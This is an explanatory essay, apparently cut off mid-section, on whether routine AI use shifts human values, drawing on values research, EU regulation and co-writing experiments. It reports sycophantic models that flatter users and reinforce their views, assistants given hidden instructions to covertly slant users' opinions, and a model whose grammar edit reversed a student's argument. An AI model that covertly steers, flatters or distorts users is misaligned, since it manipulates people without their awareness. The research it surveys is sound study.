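# Does everyday AI use change human values more than rare high-stakes use?

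## What value drift means and how everyday AI could cause it

Value drift is a gradual change in people's values that they did not choose and might not endorse if they thought it over. Families, schools, churches and advertisers have long shaped values, and people rarely choose these influences. Artificial intelligence (AI) is another influence, and most people encounter it in routine uses such as search, feeds, drafting and ordinary advice, where no single exchange has serious consequences.

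On one such day, a woman with a sore knee types a question into a search engine and reads the AI-written summary instead of opening the links below it. On the train she scrolls through a feed that an algorithm has arranged for her. At work she starts a sentence in an email and accepts the ending the software suggests. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether to miss a cousin's wedding for a work trip that could help her get promoted.

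By the end of the day, she has probably picked up a belief about knees and perhaps a slightly lower opinion of some politician, but her values almost certainly haven't changed. She has thousands more days like this one to come, though, and so does a large part of the adult population. Over that time, could they come to care more about promotions and less about weddings without anyone having argued that they should?

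### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a scan rarely helps with a certain kind of knee pain. An attitude is an opinion for or against one particular thing, such as the death penalty. A value is a lasting goal or standard, such as honesty, security or personal success, that guides a person's choices across many situations.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that much survey research relies on. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance", that guide people's lives. "Transsituational" means that the same value can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. The variation in importance is even more important to the definition. Most people care to some degree about both achievement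 and kindness, so we learn much more about someone from how they rank their values than from a list of them. The ranking matters because almost any action serves some values and conflicts with others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it may also mean giving up some pleasure, excitement and independence. Whether a person goes depends on how they rank those values.

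Schwartz (2022) sorts values into ten broad types and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change (independence, novelty) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). On this picture, value drift would usually change how a person ranks their values rather than remove one. For example, achievement could gradually come to outrank benevolence, so that the person chooses a work trip over a wedding. Schwartz adds that people rarely think about their values in everyday decisions, and notice them when an action sets two cherished values against each other. Someone whose ranking had shifted a little might therefore have no occasion to notice for a long time.

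This makes values hard to measure and limits what many experiments on AI can show. A person who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant and open-minded, or may, as Schwartz points out, belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. The same attitude can come from nearly opposite values. So an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds about the death penalty does not by itself show that the chatbot changed their values. To infer values from attitudes, researchers would need to ask many questions across many areas of life and find a consistent pattern in the answers. If AI use shifted dozens of unrelated opinions in the same direction, that would be fairly good evidence that people's values had changed.

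Schwartz attributes differences in values both to inborn needs and temperament and to social experience. Temperament limits how much any influence can change a person's values. Parents and teachers, for example, have to tolerate some love of pleasure and excitement, however disruptive they find it. Regular conversation with an AI would count as social experience, and presumably its influence is limited in the same way.

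### When a change counts as drift

Value drift combines a change people didn't choose with doubt about whether they endorse it. A useful definition can't count every change as damage, because people also change their values for good reasons. If a friend persuades the woman with the sore knee that she has treated her sister unfairly, she may give fairness more weight from then on. Her ranking has changed, but she followed the reasons and could repeat them. Someone who gives up beef after reading about its emissions may have learned a fact without changing any values. Moral progress, meaning change towards better values, can also be slow and largely unplanned. Societies that once accepted slavery came to condemn it, and hardly anyone wants the older ranking back.

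Endorsement is an unreliable test, though, because people judge a change in their values by the values they now hold. Someone who has come to care more about status may well approve of the change. It seems fairer to ask whether they would still accept it if they knew what had caused it. Many people would hesitate if the cause was that a chatbot happened to mention career prospects first, a few hundred times. But this test doesn't settle every case either, since people who know they got their religion from their parents often keep it with a clear conscience.

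AI could also work against drift. In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill described two ways an assistant might answer someone with an ethical dilemma. It could work out what the user most wants in that moment, or it could help the user reflect on their values and reach a more considered view. MacAskill thinks society would broadly prefer the second, and that it would be a mistake, at least for now, for an assistant to tell users that a particular moral theory is true. Someone who changed their priorities after an assistant helped them reflect in this way would not have drifted, even if they would never have changed without AI.

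### Rare events and common ones

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill described two categories of situations in which an AI system's behaviour matters most. The first is "very rare but very high-stakes scenarios", such as a constitutional crisis, a group trying to seize power, or an AI system instructed to shape the next generation of AI systems. The second is a broad category of cases that each have "kind of medium stakes" but together add up to something very important. His examples include AI's effects on people's ability to reason and reflect morally, how much they come to trust it, and whether they see it as a tool or as a being with moral status.

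MacAskill and Davidson (2026) make the same division in *The importance of AI character*. They argue that modest effects could add up to an enormous one over hundreds of millions of interactions, but concede that market competition and users' instructions limit the effect a model's dispositions can have.

The two categories would affect values by different routes. The winners of a coup can decide whose values count before they change anyone's mind, and can use schools and newspapers to do that later. Everyday use leaves power where it is and would have to change what people care about, one exchange at a time. MacAskill ranks both categories among the highest stakes and doesn't say which is higher. His account of the common cases also assumes that their effect "adds up", which needs checking because small effects can fade or offset each other.

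### How many people use AI

AI use is widespread in the US. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. About a quarter (24%) used one every day, and 4% said they did so almost constantly. 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had ever read one, so some people may be getting information from AI without noticing.

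In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. Only 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The conversations in which values are most likely to come up are therefore much less common than the overall usage figure suggests, though one in ten adults is still a lot of people.

ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains. Google's search summaries had an even larger audience a year earlier, with more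 than 2 billion monthly users, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*.

People who see AI summaries don't necessarily trust them. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an August 2025 survey, found that 53% of people who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

### Five questions for every case

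Reach, then, is only part of the matter. To compare a search summary with a coup, one has to ask of each:

1. How many people does it reach?
2. How far does it move them?
3. Do the pushes share a direction, or do they cancel?
4. How long does the change last?
5. Can anyone undo it?

Researchers usually report how far people move as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas and to fill in a version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 6. For one dilemma, 150 of the adults first talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the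 models to help people think but not to recommend anything. Straight afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals such as success, relative to social ones, than those who had only read. The gap was between 0.31 and 0.43 points, depending on the model. The standard deviation at the outset was roughly 0.84 points, so the largest gap is 0.43 ÷ 0.84, or *d* = 0.51. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the group with the largest gap now gave more relative weight to personal goals than about 70% of those who had only read.

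That is a sizeable shift for ten minutes. Most effects that could matter across a population would be far smaller, too small to notice in a single person. A *d* of 0.05 moves someone in the middle of the population from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of 52%. But on a question that splits people evenly, it would turn 50–50 into 52–48, which among a billion people means 20 million switching sides.

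Whether such shifts build up depends heavily on their direction. If a thousand exchanges each move a person by a thousandth of a standard deviation in the same direction, and nothing fades, the total is a full standard deviation. If each shift is equally likely to go either way, the typical total is about 0.03 standard deviations. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, all three models moved people in nearly the same direction, although rival companies make them and nobody had asked them to influence people.

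AI use can also change individual users' values without changing the average, if it pushes different users in opposite directions. This is partly what worries MacAskill in the 80,000 Hours interview about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Companies may remove the worst excesses but leave models that quietly reinforce each user's existing political or ethical views. People on both sides would then become more extreme while the average stayed the same, so a study that looked only at averages would find no effect.

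Persistence, the share of a change that remains after a given time, matters as much as size. Suppose daily use shifts someone's values by 0.01 standard deviations each day, and 90% of the accumulated change survives from one day to the next. The total will never exceed 0.1 standard deviations. If 99% survives, it can approach 1. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shift had shrunk to near zero by the next task, which participants did without AI, and a change that short-lived doesn't accumulate. The authors note that a person's broader ranking of values generally shifts only over years, but they also cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

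However, the values active at the moment of a decision predict that decision best. Someone who consults a chatbot before every hard choice could therefore choose differently each time, and live a rather different life, even if their ranking of values outside those moments never changed. Strictly speaking, this would not be value drift, but the effect on other people, such as a cousin whose wedding they skip, might be the same.

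How long a change lasts is separate from how easily it can be reversed. A change may last for decades only because nothing has disturbed it, then reverse quickly when something does. The extreme case of a change that is hard to reverse is lock-in, where some beliefs or values become dominant and very hard to change. A successful coup might cause lock-in suddenly, if the victors could silence everyone who disagreed. Everyday AI use could cause it only slowly, perhaps by reducing the number of people who still hold the older view and can argue for it.

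The source of an everyday influence is easy to remove, at least technically. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it cut users off overnight from an older model, GPT-4o, and many protested. One version of GPT-4o had been extremely sycophantic, but MacAskill, who read many of the complaints, told 80,000 Hours that most of these users seemed to miss a friend more than the flattery. Withdrawing the model did not affect any change it had already made in its users.

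## How EU law separates high-risk uses from everyday ones

A company can withdraw a chatbot overnight, but it may never see a reason to unless someone makes it check how the chatbot affects its users. The European Union (EU) has two relevant laws. The AI Act, its general law on AI, mostly focuses on uses such as hiring, policing and elections rather than everyday ones such as search summaries and feeds. However, the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on large online services, already covers some of the most widely used everyday products.

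### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI uses into four risk categories. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

The ban that matters most for values is Article 5's ban on manipulation. It applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that posed as a grandchild to talk pensioners out of their savings would probably be banned. One that happens to mention career prospects first when discussing a cousin's wedding would not, because leading with one consideration is hardly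 a manipulative technique.

The ban is wider than it sounds. It applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It also covers harm that accumulates over time, according to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. But a year after the ban took effect in February 2025, FPF found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

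The high-risk list, Annex III, covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Within those areas, only the uses it names count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or scoring people's credit. Companies may still sell these systems if they meet requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters. The category differs from the high-stakes uses that worry MacAskill because it includes software that grades exams, while the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

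The entry on the list that comes closer to how people form opinions covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. To count as intended for this purpose, a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it", according to the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters is therefore high-risk, and so is a tool that matches voters with parties. Software that schedules rallies is not high-risk, because voters never see its output. A general feed that recommends political posts alongside other content is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that it could influence political opinions.

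Article 50 sets the main duties for most everyday products. Companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers can learn from these labels that AI wrote a text, but not whether the text leans towards achievement or benevolence.

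The EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), six days before the requirements were due to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to a Council statement on the EU diplomatic service's page *Artificial Intelligence*. Most of Article 50 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. So at the end of 2026, the Act's duties for ordinary chatbots apply, but those for high-risk systems do not yet.

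### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA regulates services that host, spread or find other people's content. Article 27 requires online platforms that recommend content, except those run by small companies, to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing those criteria.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have further duties once the Commission designates them as "very large". Article 38 requires them to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

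Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) come closest to addressing value drift. At least once a year, a very large service must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. These include effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. The service must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks it finds, such as changing an algorithm. These duties apply even if nobody has proved that a particular person suffered significant harm. Independent auditors check the service's compliance. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved outside researchers can also request data to study the risks.

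On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave its developer, OpenAI, until January 2027 to comply with these duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. This was the first such designation for an AI chatbot, Hajdari (2026) notes in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

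### Four everyday products under both laws

The ban on harmful manipulation applies to any AI system. Beyond that, the duties differ a good deal from product to product.

| Product | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | Marks on generated text, but not for standard editing | Usually none |
| AI search summary | Disclosure and marks on generated text | Risk assessment and mitigation, if the search engine is very large |
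| Feed | None for ranking ordinary posts | Explanation of the ranking; if very large, also a version without profiling, and risk assessment and mitigation |
| General chatbot | Disclosure and marks on generated text; possibly high-risk if it gives voting advice | Risk assessment and mitigation for ChatGPT's search function; unsettled for ordinary chat |

Writing assistants are subject to the fewest duties. The exemption for standard editing clearly covers a tool that corrects commas, but clearly not one that drafts a whole email from a short instruction. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a tool that suggests the second half of a sentence. Even a writing assistant used in politics can be exempt from the high-risk rules. The draft guidelines give the example of a tool that rewords a finished campaign text to convey the values a party prioritises. It could be exempt because it only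 improves something a person has already written.

The DSA normally doesn't apply to writing assistants either, since they neither publish content nor search the web. It might apply to an assistant inside a designated service, because the Commission has indicated that large AI models in such services could be covered, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

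The same reasoning matters more for search summaries. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so Google's risk assessments should cover the AI summaries at the top of its results. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether these summaries weaken media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. That investigation concerns which sources survive, and only indirectly what readers come to believe.

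Feeds have the most duties under the DSA and almost none under the AI Act. The AI Act's marking rules don't apply to them because ranking other people's posts doesn't generate content, but AI that targets political adverts in the same feed does count as high-risk. This seems an odd place to draw the line if the aim is to protect public opinion, because ordinary posts fill most of a feed and experiments suggest that their ranking can change opinions too. The DSA does cover ranking, but its option of a feed without profiling helps only the people who switch to it.

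ChatGPT's position is the least settled, because it can answer either by searching the web or from the model alone. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine write that most people experience ChatGPT mainly in other ways. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't, OpenAI might have to assess the risks of a web-based answer about knee pain, but not the risks of wedding advice that comes from the model alone.

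The AI Act's draft guidelines treat a general chatbot as outside the high-risk category if it has sufficient election safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about elections. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could be high-risk, and asks the Commission to say so more clearly in the final guidelines, expected by the end of 2026. A company could satisfy this rule by changing how its chatbot answers questions about elections, without changing its advice about careers, families and money.

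### Why value drift is hard to regulate

Suppose an assistant changes the minds of two in every hundred users on some question. To apply the ban on manipulation, a regulator would need to show that someone made a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made. But nobody could tell which users the assistant had influenced, and those users may be no worse off. The high-risk list wouldn't help either, because it depends on a system's intended purpose, and companies don't sell assistants as tools for changing their users' priorities.

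The DSA could cover such a shift on a political issue, as a risk to civic discourse. A gradual move from benevolence towards achievement is harder to classify. A company could perhaps treat it as a threat to freedom of thought, which is a fundamental right in the EU, but the DSA doesn't mention changes in values as a separate risk. A company that never looked for them would probably not be penalised.

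Each company also assesses only its own service. If rival companies' models all push in the same direction, as they did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, each company could honestly report a small effect, and no one would be responsible for the combined effect.

### The case for regulating by severity

Proportionality is one reason to concentrate on severe harm. According to the draft guidelines, a closed list of high-risk uses spares most systems unnecessary burdens. Without the list, every email tool would need the same paperwork as software that decides who gets a loan.

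The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk comparable to those already there. In its first yearly review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission insists on "demonstrable" risk and says that novelty or public concern is not enough. The criteria do include how widely people are likely to use a system. But many member states told the Commission that they saw no need to extend the list yet, partly because the high-risk rules had not started to apply. Value drift would be hard to use as grounds for adding a use anyway, since researchers have not yet shown that ordinary AI use changes people's values for long.

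The more troubling problem is the threat to free expression. The draft guidelines call political influencing "a legitimate activity", and newspapers, churches and charities all try to change what people care about. If a regulator had to prevent value drift itself, it would have to decide which ranking of values people should have kept, and a government with that power might well change people's values more than the chatbots did.

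The United States gives this concern much more weight. Congress has passed no general AI law like the EU's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ranking of posts as expression that the First Amendment protects, but left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A federal law requiring platforms to reduce their feeds' effect on civic discourse would therefore face a serious legal challenge. States have passed narrower laws. California, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some limits on high-stakes use depend on negotiation instead, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

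The free-expression argument is much weaker against a duty to measure an effect than against a duty to correct it, because a company can assess how its service affects civic discourse without anyone deciding what the public should believe. The DSA's systemic-risk rules include both duties. The AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and the voluntary code of practice for them lists manipulation aimed at large populations as one of those risks.

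Measurement would also help fill the gap in evidence. Once ChatGPT's new duties apply in January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, and others will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface. They could test whether ChatGPT's answers on contested questions lean in a consistent direction. They would need to follow people over time to find out whether users' views shift in the same direction. Private conversations about matters such as a wedding or a promotion will probably be the hardest data to obtain.

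## Writing assistants whose suggestions lean one way

EU law regulates writing assistants less strictly than large search engines or feeds, but there is unusually direct evidence that writing assistants can change opinions. In three experiments, people who wrote with a biased assistant came to agree with its views more than people who wrote alone did, and most of those who used the assistant didn't notice the bias.

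These assistants work like the autocomplete in an email program. When the writer pauses, a possible continuation appears in grey after the cursor. The writer can press tab to accept it, or ignore it and keep typing.

### Three experiments with biased suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Each time the software requested a continuation from the model, it added a hidden instruction to the participant's text. For half of the participants with an assistant, the instruction was to explain why social media was good for society, and for the other half, why it was bad.

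The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue that social media is good, and the critical one did the same for the opposite view. In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by *d* = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

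Laziness doesn't explain why people's essays leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant, and people who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards its side, though less than those who rushed.

Some of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, this time running on GPT-3.5, whose suggestions of about 24 words argued for testing. A third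 group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated topics to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, this difference would be an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.4, twice that in the 2023 experiment.

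The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant did. This is probably the most informative result, because both groups saw a similar case for testing. If the arguments alone had caused the assistant's effect, the list should have been about as effective. However, the groups may have paid different amounts of attention, because a list is easy to skim and a suggestion appears just when the writer is looking for something to say.

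In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything, so they could see how far each person's views moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and it leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

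Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, about 30% of those whose view the assistant opposed noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose view it supported.

The researchers also told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but the shift was no smaller in either group. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who told Dolan that similar warnings have worked against misinformation. One possible reason is that misinformation is false, so a reader who has been warned can reject it, while an argument from the constitution is just as strong when software selected it for its slant. The warning also doesn't supply the opposing arguments that the assistant left out, so the writer still has to think of them.

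All three experiments measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants' attitudes was probably temporary. The experiments also don't show whether anyone's values changed, because each participant wrote about only one issue.

### How writing with an assistant could change a mind

One explanation is that writing the essay changes the writer's opinion. The writer accepts a suggestion, or borrows its point, and the essay becomes more favourable to testing than it would have been. When a survey then asks for their opinion, they work it out partly from what they have just written. Psychologists call this self-perception, and expect it to be strongest in people who had no firm view beforehand. People who did have one may feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having written something that contradicts their view, and adjust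 the view to fit the essay.

Another explanation is that the suggestions crowd out the writer's own arguments. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant, and played back each session so they could say what they had been thinking. Writers normally search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. With the assistant, one participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." A suggestion often arrived before the participants had finished searching, and they switched to deciding whether they agreed with it.

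Participants often accepted a suggestion just because it wasn't wrong. They then added an example from their own lives, which made the assistant's point personal. Some of those who disagreed wrote a rebuttal instead, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. If the assistant had suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the essay covered it were about four times as high. In the parts that participants wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

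These ratios may overstate the effect, because an assistant continues whatever the writer has started. Someone who types that their sister can't put her phone down is likely to get a suggestion about addiction. Comparing the groups is safer, since the researchers assigned people to them at random. This comparison also suggests an effect, because people with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone did.

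A third explanation is that co-writing doesn't feel like persuasion, so people don't defend themselves against it. The writers in the interviews felt in control because they could reject or delete any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

Crowding out seems to have the best support of these explanations. It would explain why the assistant had more effect than the list and why, in Dolan's account, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text. That last finding needs some care because these people chose to accept nothing and may have differed from the control group in other ways.

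The data are also consistent with people inferring their views from their own writing. The 2023 assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, but those who already partly agreed with it would have accepted more of them anyway. The two processes are hard to separate because suggestions also affect the sentences people write themselves. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

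There is plenty of evidence that people don't notice the influence, but less evidence that not noticing makes them susceptible. If it did, a warning should have helped. Persuasion by good arguments may well play some part too. However, essays in the 2023 experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a gradual change if the assistant's arguments had been persuading people.

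### Slants that nobody chose

In these experiments the researchers chose the slant, but an assistant's suggestions can be slanted without anyone intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of them received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no instructions about culture. For Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

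Many Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but the way they wrote about it changed. Essays about Diwali written without the assistant often described religious rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Those written with it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit almost any festival.

The researchers also used software to score how similar the essays were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, out of a maximum of 1. AI moved Indian writers towards the Americans' natural style (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved American writers towards the Indians' (*d* = 0.12). The leave emails also became harder to tell apart, even though they contained few explicit references to culture. A program could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when they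 were written without AI, but only 60% of the time when they were written with it.

This study was small and measured writing rather than values. Participants completed a short version of Schwartz's values survey, but the researchers used it to confirm that the Indians and Americans differed, not to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values.

Assistants can also change how a writer's opinions come across. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to help them write, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main experiment, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced another version of each paragraph, based on the writer's own paragraph, notes or level of agreement with the proposal, and the writer could edit it until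 it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

Other people then rated the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. With AI, writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8) and more hopeful (9.1), but less angry. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics rated. The three models changed readers' impressions in much the same direction.

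Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers that it might, they were no more likely to edit the AI's text or to prefer their own. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either.

This kind of distortion need not favour either side. If supporters of a policy sound keener and its opponents sound more hostile, readers will think the two sides are further apart, even though the average opinion is the same. The study measured how readers saw the writers, so the writers may not have changed their minds. It also found that AI text persuaded readers more when it distorted the writer more.

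Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that AI could also make writing less opinionated. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use however they liked. The proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied on it heavily than among people without it. Heavy users chose to rely on it that much, so they may already have cared less about the question. People who used it mainly for information or advice wrote much like those without one.

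The two studies' results probably differ because writers in the UK experiment gave the model an opinion to express, while those in the American one could give it the question without stating an opinion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly towards supporting self-driving cars. This happened to some extent even when the researchers asked only for better grammar. One student had argued that the benefits of these cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku's grammar correction changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

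The evidence on scientific peer review is more relevant to values, because it concerns the standards people apply. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews for a leading AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated. These reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear or significant. The reviewers' own standards may not have changed, but researchers who want their papers accepted might start writing to meet the standards in the AI-generated reviews.

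There is less evidence about speech. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that people were beginning to adopt chatbots' language patterns when they spoke. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports on a March 2026 opinion paper whose authors argue that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think. Even if they are right about speech, a change in how people talk doesn't show a change in their values, because a manager can pick up a chatbot's wording without caring any more about promotions.

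### What a commercial assistant would have to do

To reproduce the shift in attitudes, a company would need an assistant that kept suggesting one side of an issue even when the writer argued for the other. In early trials, Jakesch and colleagues found that when people argued strongly for the other side, the model continued their argument. To prevent this, they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it may often reinforce the opinion the writer already had.

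The assistant would probably also have to suggest whole sentences, since a few words rarely contain an argument. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier research finding that longer suggestions may have more influence on the opinions people express. The suggestions would need to appear before the writer had settled on a point, and the writer would need to be discussing a contested topic, such as fracking, which would rarely come up in an email about meeting rooms.

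Slanting a writing assistant is not technically difficult. The 2023 experiment needed only a few lines of hidden text and no retraining of the model. A company could do the same to millions of users on a single issue in the weeks before a vote. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on all three experiments, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The AI Act would class such an assistant as high-risk if its purpose was to influence votes, but someone would first have to discover the slant, and users probably wouldn't.

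An assistant without hidden instructions would presumably have a weaker slant, and its slant might vary by topic. But people use writing assistants far more often than participants did in any of the experiments, and a popular model could shift all its users' views in the same direction. Whether those small shifts would add up depends on how long each one lasts, which none of the experiments measured.

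## AI summaries at the top of search results

An AI summary can influence anyone who looks something up, not just people writing with an AI assistant. Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, usually appear above the ordinary results and combine material from several web pages into one answer. In an experiment with one-sided summaries, people's attitudes moved about as far as in the 2023 study of the biased writing assistant, even though the page also showed results for the other side. Google's real summaries are probably less one-sided, and nobody has measured how long such shifts last.

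### From a list of sources to one answer

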